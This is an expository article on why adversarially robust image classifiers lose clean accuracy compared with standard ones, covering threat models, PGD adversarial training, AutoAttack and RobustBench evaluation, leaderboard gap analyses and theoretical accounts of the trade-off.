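# Why robust models are less accurate than fragile ones, and whether the gap can be closed

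## What is a robust model, and how is it tested?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a score to each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs through labelled pictures and adjusts the weights a little each time the scores are off. The trained network is very accurate on ordinary pictures, but anyone who has its weights can usually compute a change to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, that turns the right answer into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that there were already more than 3,000 papers on the subject by 2020.

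A robust model is trained or built to answer correctly even when someone deliberately alters the input within stated limits. A fragile model, which papers usually call "standard" or "vanilla", is trained only for accuracy on ordinary inputs. Robust models resist many deliberate alterations, but they tend to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

### Pictures and permitted changes

Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 input values. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly process them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

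A model's robustness is defined relative to a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make to the input. Croce and colleagues write the threat model as a set Δ of allowed changes δ. An attack on a picture x with correct label y succeeds if some δ in Δ makes the classifier give x + δ a label other than y. Usually Δ contains every change up to a size ε, called the perturbation budget. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance.

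The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel at the same time, each by up to eight levels. For ImageNet the standard is 4/255. The standard ℓ2 budget on the CIFAR sets is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by half the range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values, moving each by only about 2.3 levels. With either type of budget, the usual assumption is that the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights.

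Researchers chose these budgets by convention, so that the true label should stay the same whatever the attacker does. This mostly holds, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that people no longer recognise as the labelled thing. A small ℓ∞ ball also leaves out some changes an attacker might make in practice, such as a slight rotation, which can change thousands of values by far more than eight levels. Croce and colleagues treat resistance to small changes within these budgets as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

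Three figures describe a classifier's performance under a given threat model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it gets right. Robust accuracy is strictly the share it gets right under every permitted change, but in practice it is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which there is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can cause an error.

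### Why changes nobody can see add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even the simplest classifiers have the weakness, and the arithmetic is short. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products; a positive total means "cat", say, and a negative one "dog". Take a CIFAR-sized picture with 3,072 inputs and a total of +0.9, and let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes pulls the total down by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, which is nothing much. But there are 3,072 of them and they all pull the same way:

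3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The total falls from +0.9 to about −0.06 and the cat becomes a dog.

In general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the budget per input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Bigger pictures have more inputs, so the total shift grows even though the budget per input stays the same. With the same average weight and half the budget, the score for an ImageNet picture could shift by 23.6.

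The direction of each change matters as much as its size. If the attacker moved each input up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the total would typically shift by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than if the attacker chose each direction deliberately. This is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly but mislabel an adversarial one that looks cleaner.

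Real linear classifiers behave as the sum predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using MNIST, an older and easier collection of digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

Deep networks are not linear, so the example gives the intuition but not the whole cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account. A common kind of network divides its possible inputs into many regions and behaves linearly within each one. A picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region if the linear account were complete, but the paper found them in different regions. It also found that the network was less linear along the adversarial direction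 than along a random one.

### Adversarial training

Because random noise cancels out, training on noisy pictures does very little to protect a model from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues compared small networks that classify MNIST digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. One trained with random noise of the full budget on every pixel misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on adversarial examples, regenerated as the weights changed, misclassified 17.9%.

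Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the average:

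minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss on a picture the most under the current weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change. In practice, the program alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, it runs an attack, computes the loss on the attacked versions, and updates the weights. The next batch needs a new attack because the earlier adversarial examples were computed against the old weights.

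Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name has stuck, though the attack climbs). One step of it is:

new δ = project( δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to the input) )

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, the gradient shows whether raising each input value slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately and there is no reason to move any value by less than the full step. The step size α is typically 2/255, or two colour levels. If a value is already seven levels above the original and its gradient is positive, the step raises it to nine, and the projection brings it back to the limit of eight. If the gradient is negative, the value drops from seven to five. All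 3,072 values change together, and the program then recomputes the gradient at the new image, because the network is nonlinear and the best direction at the start may not be the best one two steps later. Ten steps of two levels are enough to move a value across its full 16-level range.

PGD appears to be a good enough attack to train on. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Rare and much worse points may still exist, but gradient methods did not find them. At the budgets they used, networks trained on attacks that take a single large step learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

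Robust training takes far more computation than ordinary training because of the repeated PGD steps. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of running a picture through the network once. An ordinary training iteration takes about three, one to get the scores and roughly two more to work back from the loss to a correction for every weight. A PGD step takes about two, because it works back only to the picture and not to the weights. Ten steps therefore take 20, and one pass on the unaltered picture makes 21. Their training loss, called TRADES, compares the network's output on the attacked picture with its output on the original, so the weight update has to process both pictures, which takes six more. The total is 27 forward passes per iteration, nine times as many as in ordinary training.

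Mądry and colleagues applied the method to a wide CIFAR-10 network, whose clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### Testing a robust model

Those last three figures come from the same network with the same weights, tested with different attacks. When an attack finds a change that causes an error, it proves that the network is not robust on that picture. When it finds none, the picture may be safe or the attack may be too weak, and the attack alone can't show which. A tested robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack can lower it but never raise it. Computing the true figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, and no known method can do it for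 large networks. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a picture without a proof of safety may still be safe. One MNIST network has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a tested robust accuracy of 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. For most networks the bounds are much further apart.

Weak testing was a serious problem for years. Researchers tested their own defences, often with one attack and badly chosen settings, and others later broke those defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each maximising a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random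 trial changes to square patches, using the network's scores but not its gradients. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Using several kinds of attack matters because a network can defeat one kind without being any more robust. If its scores are so far apart that it gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 79.67% of the pictures correctly under the PGD variant with the usual loss, but only 40.22% under the four attacks together. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's answers, made ordinary PGD work much better.

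They then ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One network fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group fell much less, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on each submission and list clean accuracy beside robust accuracy. They exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because such designs often obstruct standard attacks without being harder to fool. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column for the best known robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in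 *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard: 98 for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget and 20 under the ℓ2 budget, 38 for CIFAR-100, and 30 for ImageNet.

The main merit of AutoAttack figures is that they can be compared with one another, but they are not a definitive measure of a model's robustness. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) decline to treat them as ground truth because the result depends on the attack, the norm and the settings. They also object that AutoAttack is slow, taking 5.4 hours to test one large ImageNet model on 1,000 pictures.

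### One fragile network and one robust network

The fragile network here is a WideResNet-28-10, a common design 28 layers deep and ten times the basic width. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.78% on clean pictures and 0% under attack at 8/255. This means that every test picture can be changed by at most eight levels per value so that the network misclassifies it.

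The robust network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is a much larger WideResNet-94-16. They trained it adversarially on 500 million pictures, most of them made by image generators. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%.

| Errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures | Unaltered | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile WideResNet-28-10 | 522 | 10,000 |
| Robust WideResNet-94-16 | 632 | 2,629 |

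The second column is expected, but the first is odd. A threat model also permits leaving the picture unchanged, so a network that gives the right answer everywhere within the budget must also get the original right. Robust training therefore already includes the clean task. Yet the robust network makes 110 more mistakes on the original pictures, despite being bigger and having 10,000 times as many training pictures as CIFAR-10 supplies. Because of those advantages, the comparison understates the loss. When Mądry and colleagues kept the network the same, clean accuracy fell by 7.9 points.

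## How far behind are robust models?

The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI named the loss of clean accuracy the "robustness tax" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The term is modeled on "alignment tax", the performance that developers give up to make an AI system safe. If the robustness tax is high, anyone who wants the most accurate model has to use a fragile one. FAR.AI inferred that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially easy to attack.

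FAR.AI's main example came from ImageNet, where DensePure, a system with provable guarantees, had the best certified accuracy in 2022 but a clean accuracy of only 84%. A fragile network called AmoebaNet-A had reached that level in 2018, and by 2022 the best fragile model, CoCa, was at 91.0%. FAR.AI also cited DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to remove possible alterations before the picture goes to a classifier. DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 74% on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of 43% at 4/255. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, the same step lowered clean accuracy from 99.43% to 94%.

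Only the CelebA-HQ comparison isolates the effect of the defence. The seven-point gap between DensePure and CoCa also reflects any differences in size, design and training data. A four-year lag is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how fast fragile models were improving at the time. FAR.AI pointed to two training methods that recover some clean accuracy by adapting the alterations to each training picture. It also suggested comparing the records for clean and robust accuracy over time, and Bunzel published a similar comparison in July 2026.

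### 186 robust models and their fragile counterparts

Bunzel calculated the accuracy gap by subtracting a fragile model's clean accuracy from that of each adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard. The gap is negative when the robust model is less accurate. Bunzel compared each robust model with four fragile ones. Three came from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results: the best model, the median model, and the best model up to the year the robust one appeared. The fourth had the same architecture as the robust model but ordinary training.

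The table gives the mean gap in percentage points on each of the four tracks. The last column includes only the models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for a fragile model with exactly the same architecture.

| Track | Robust models | Best fragile | Best of the same year | Median fragile | Same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
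| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

On average, robust models are less accurate than fragile ones on every track, whichever reference is used. Bunzel attributes the small gap on the ℓ2 track to its weaker threat model. A few robust models beat a fragile model matched by architecture, but the largest margins are 0.40 points on the ℓ2 track and 0.39 on ImageNet. Both margins are uncertain, because the ℓ2 match is only approximate and the ImageNet reference was trained with the original recipe for its architecture. Bunzel chose not to use the versions trained with improved recipes.

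Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models, but for 94 of them nobody had published the accuracy of a fragile model with the same design, so he used a related network. For example, he matched the WideResNet-70-16, which is common among the leading robust models, with a WideResNet-40-8. The last two columns show that these substitutions have little effect on the CIFAR-10 comparison.

On CIFAR-100, the stand-in appears to have introduced an error. Bunzel puts a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points behind its fragile counterpart, which implies a fragile accuracy of 95.34%. He uses the same figure for the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. His CIFAR-100 reference for the comparable WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%, which would put the robust network 5.6 points behind. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries contain a WideResNet-70-16. If all nine have the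 wrong reference, correcting it to 80.75% changes the mean gap from −17.47 to about −14.0, which agrees with the exact matches. With that correction, adversarial training lowers accuracy for the same architecture by about 4 to 14 points across the four tracks, rather than by up to 17.5.

Some of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track are failed defences, and RobustBench lists four with a robust accuracy below 2%. The smallest exact-match gap on this track, 2.18 points, belongs to one of these, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% robust accuracy. The largest gap to the best fragile model, 54.77 points, belongs to a five-layer network with provable guarantees and a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Leaving out the four failed defences would widen the mean gap by only about 0.2 points, but the smallest and largest gaps are poor guides to how much accuracy models lose when they are made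 robust.

### Why the reference matters so much

The robust WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson's group has a clean accuracy of 93.68% on CIFAR-10. That is between one and nearly six percentage points behind fragile models, depending on which one is used for comparison.

| Fragile reference on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on Papers with Code | 99.50% | −5.82 |
| Median model on Papers with Code | 98.90% | −5.22 |
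| WideResNet-28-10, as its designers reported it | 96.00% | −2.32 |
| WideResNet-40-8, as its designers reported it | 95.34% | −1.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as RobustBench lists it | 94.78% | −1.10 |

The best fragile model makes 50 errors on the 10,000 test pictures, and the robust network makes 632. Two rows use the same design, but their accuracies differ by 1.22 points. That is more than the gap in the last row, so the fragile network's training recipe can matter as much as the other network's robustness.

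The best fragile model is the right reference for someone who only wants the most accurate classifier and needs to know how much accuracy they would lose with a robust one. It is a poor guide to the effect of adversarial training, because it differs from robust models in other ways too. On CIFAR-100, the best fragile model is 15.3 points more accurate than a fragile WideResNet-28-10. Neither was trained to be robust, so that difference comes from size, design, data and training recipe. It makes up about half of the mean gap of 29.5 points.

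Training data probably explains a large part of the gap. According to its paper, CoCa, the ImageNet leader, is a model of images and text trained to write captions. ImageNet has class labels but no captions, so CoCa must have learned from other datasets. BiT-L, the CIFAR-10 leader of 2019, comes from work on transferring networks from large general datasets to smaller tasks. By contrast, Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models as using no additional training data.

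Bunzel tried to allow for this by repeating the comparison with only those fragile models that Papers with Code marks as using no extra data. The filter seems to have failed for the top models, because the best model marked this way has the same accuracy as the best model overall on all three collections (99.50%, 96.08% and 91.00%). The "no extra data" gaps to the best model therefore add no information to the ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the filter evidently did not remove CoCa. Bunzel warns that the marking may be unreliable.

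Comparing robust and fragile models of the same architecture still leaves a difference in training data, which often favours the robust model. Many of the leading robust networks on CIFAR-10 were trained on 20 million or more generated images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The published accuracies of their fragile counterparts mostly come from training on the 50,000 original images. For these pairs, the gap probably understates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

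The median depends on which results people happened to submit. The ImageNet list has 105 entries for fragile models, with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that were given only one or a few examples of each class. The CIFAR lists have 20 to 22 entries each. Some results are missing. Bunzel gives 80.62% as the best ImageNet accuracy in 2018, but FAR.AI cites 84% for AmoebaNet-A that year. Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, had trimmed the lists before Bunzel used them.

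### The most robust model on each track

MeanSparse leads all four tracks in Bunzel's ranking by AutoAttack. Its developers add it to an already trained robust network, where it suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals around their averages. This is meant to weaken adversarial changes while leaving ordinary classification almost intact.

| Track | Network with MeanSparse | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap to best fragile |
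|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | −5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −3.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −20.95 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | −12.20 |

These robust accuracies are probably too high. RobustBench's current leaderboards include a stronger attack on the MeanSparse networks, a version of PGD that replaces the operation MeanSparse adds with a smoother one when computing gradients. In three cases, this attack turns the apparent gain from MeanSparse into a small loss. The CIFAR-10 network falls from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse. A second CIFAR-10 network falls from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without it. The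 ℓ2 and ImageNet figures in the table come from AutoAttack alone, so they may also be too high.

The unmodified networks therefore lead the two CIFAR ℓ∞ leaderboards. MeanSparse lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the clean accuracy gaps hardly change. The leaders' gaps are not unusual. Each track's ten most robust models trail the best fragile model by an average of 5.85 points on the main CIFAR-10 track, 5.70 on the ℓ2 track, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

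The smallest gap on the main CIFAR-10 track is 4.27 points. Bunzel attributes it to MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a fragile one, but the leaderboard lists the corresponding clean accuracy, 95.23%, under an earlier model of the same kind.

### Is the gap shrinking?

Bunzel also averaged the clean accuracy of the robust models by year of publication and compared each average with the best accuracy of any fragile model up to that year. The gaps below are calculated from his figures.

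| Year | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, robust mean | Best fragile | Gap | ImageNet, robust mean | Best fragile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 93.57% | −6.43 | – | 80.62% | – |
| 2019 | 86.99% | 99.37% | −12.38 | 62.56% | 87.54% | −24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 99.50% | −14.94 | 60.25% | 90.20% | −29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 99.50% | −11.11 | – | 90.20% | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 99.50% | −12.00 | 72.64% | 91.00% | −18.36 |
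| 2023 | 93.16% | 99.50% | −6.34 | 75.88% | 91.00% | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 99.50% | −8.08 | 77.35% | 91.00% | −13.65 |

On ImageNet the gap more than halved between 2020 and 2024. The best fragile accuracy rose by only 0.8 points over that period, so nearly all of the change came from better robust models. On CIFAR-10 the gap widened sharply in 2019, when the best fragile model improved by almost six points. It peaked at 14.94 points in 2020 and then began to narrow. The 2018 starting point is weak because it is based on a single robust network, from Mądry's group.

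The mean gap rose from 6.34 to 8.08 points in 2024 mostly because researchers submitted a different mix of models, not because robust models got worse. All four 2023 models used generated pictures, but three of the ten CIFAR-10 entries for 2024 did not. Those three average 86.0% clean accuracy, while the other seven average 93.7%, slightly above the 2023 mean.

Calendar years, the unit FAR.AI originally used, are a poor measure of this progress. The best fragile accuracy on Bunzel's ImageNet list has not changed since 2022, and 99.50% on CIFAR-10 leaves hardly any room to improve. If fragile models stop improving, robust models can be many years behind and still be catching up.

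The tables in Bunzel are more reliable than some of the figure captions. One caption gives 64% as the upper limit for the clean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 models, although their mean is 87.49%. Others give a reference accuracy of 93.58% for fragile models on ImageNet, which is higher than that of the best model in the tables. The leaderboard supports the tables on CIFAR-10, where its ten entries from 2024 average 91.42%, the same figure that Bunzel gives.

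### Results that the leaderboard leaves out

The newest robust models in Bunzel's data date from 2024, and the data omit at least two stronger results. One comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), whose *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* presents AdvXL, a method for training very large robust networks. They used it to train a network with about a billion weights on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. The network's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 83.9% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.0%. Both figures are higher than those of the best earlier model in their comparison, which had 78.9% and 59.6%.

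AdvXL is still 7.1 points behind CoCa, but no robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's data comes within 9.5 points. It is also 1.3 points ahead of the median fragile model on his list, whereas he found no robust ImageNet model above any of his Papers with Code references. Like CoCa, AdvXL was trained on a large outside collection, so comparing the two is fairer than most comparisons on the ImageNet track. AdvXL does worse than DensePure by FAR.AI's measure, because its clean accuracy in 2024 was almost the same as AmoebaNet-A's in 2018. But its gap to the best fragile model is about the same as DensePure's.

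The other missing result concerns the CIFAR collections. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They used generated pictures as well as the originals. Their largest network has the following results under AutoAttack:

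| Track | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | −3.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | −2.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | −13.63 |

On CIFAR-100, this closes about a third of the gap between the leaderboard's top robust model and the best fragile one. On CIFAR-10, the network makes 424 errors on the unaltered test pictures, compared with 522 for the fragile WideResNet-28-10 listed on RobustBench. So a robust model can be more accurate than a fragile one if it has a better design and far more training pictures. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and a later attack could lower their robust accuracies, as happened with the MeanSparse networks, but it would not change the clean accuracies.

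Part of the remaining gap also has causes other than robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports new measurements of RobustBench's ImageNet models, all on the same 1,000 pictures. A Swin-B network has 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while a smaller ConvNeXt-S has 75.0% and 53.6%. The two are about equally robust, but the Swin-B gets about four more unaltered pictures in every hundred right. The cleanest way to separate the effect of robustness from such differences would be to train a robust and a fragile version of each network on the same pictures, with equally good recipes. Bunzel proposes part of this as future work, starting with fragile versions of the WideResNet-70-16 and WideResNet-94-16.

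## Is the loss of accuracy built into the data?

Some of the gap between robust and fragile models comes from differences in model size, training data and training recipe. But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even when the network and the pictures are the same, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the loss is built into the data, because a classifier gets part of its accuracy from patterns that an attacker can reverse, and a robust model has to do without them. If so, no amount of data, computation or ingenuity would recover the whole loss. Others think an accurate robust classifier exists for ordinary photographs, but current training fails to find it.

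### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

The best-known argument for the first view is an artificial task from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Here p is 0.95.
- Each of the other d features is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

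If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features cancels most of the noise, because the noise in each is independent. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

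An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift all the weak features against the label together. Each shift is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 1, but if y is +1, the mean of the average drops from +0.03 to −0.03 and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature drops from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign doesn't change.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 2η |
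|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination of all features | 99.95% | under 1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

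The reason lies in the inputs whose features disagree. In 5% of clean inputs the strong feature is wrong: it points to one class and the weak features point to the other, which is the true one. An attacker can produce inputs that look just like these. He takes an input whose strong feature is right and shifts the weak features by 2η, so that they now point the wrong way. The clean and the attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution, but on the clean ones the weak features are right and on the attacked ones the strong feature is. Suppose a classifier follows the strong feature on some share q of such inputs. It then makes errors on 0.05q of all clean inputs and gains correct answers on up to 0.95q of attacked ones. Each point of clean accuracy therefore buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy. (Going against both kinds of feature when they agree is a worse bargain.)

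The proof holds for every kind of classifier and for unlimited data, but it requires a task with three properties. First, the strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker can alter every other feature that could correct it. If p were 1, the strong feature would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack. Second, the budget is large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. With a budget of η/3, a sixth of what the theorem requires, their average is still right 97.7% of the time under attack, which is better than the strong feature. Third, the label stays the same after the attack, even though the altered input is now typical of the other class.

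The size of the loss depends on the numbers one chooses. In a variant from *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020), the most accurate classifier is right 94.4% of the time and a robust one 88.0% of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out the effect of training in a version of their task where the weak features are slightly stronger. For a standard kind of linear classifier, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both, so it loses several points of clean accuracy even though it works as intended.

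They then looked for the same pattern in real images, starting with linear classifiers that tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that are only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. As they added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

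Their other experiment varied the number of training pictures. With few pictures, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added pictures and eventually became a loss. This is evidence against a shortage of data as the only cause, since adding data should then have reduced the loss. But the experiment stopped at the full size of each collection, so it doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of times as many pictures.

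### Non-robust features in photographs

The artificial task contains fragile but informative features because its designers put them there. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features too.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. In the artificial task, an attack with a budget of 0.06 lowers the strong feature's average from 0.90 to 0.84, so that feature is robustly useful. The same attack lowers each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03,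 which makes the weak features non-robust.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph this way, so Ilyas and colleagues built altered training sets instead. For the main one, they trained a fragile network on CIFAR-10 and chose a class at random for each training picture. They then altered the picture with 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign it to the chosen class, and gave it that label. A picture that still looks like a dog might now be labelled "ship", and the whole set seems mislabelled to a person. New networks trained from scratch on only this set classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

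A harder version relabeled every class as the next one on the list, so that dogs became "frogs" and birds became "cats". A network that learned from what people can see in these pictures would call dogs frogs in the test and get almost everything wrong, but the accuracy was 43.7%. The faint alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. Accuracy there was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

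These patterns don't seem peculiar to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered pictures of this kind and compared their test accuracies. Adversarial examples made for the original network more often fooled the designs with higher accuracy. That would explain why an attack on one network often works on another.

Ilyas and colleagues built another training set that was meant to keep only robust features. They began with an adversarially trained network. For each training picture x, they took an unrelated picture and changed it gradually until it produced nearly the same values as x in the network's last layer before the scores. They gave the result x's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores came from the unrelated picture, so they no longer helped predict the label. As a control, they repeated the process with a fragile network. Then they trained new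 networks on each set, with no attacks during training.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from a fragile network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

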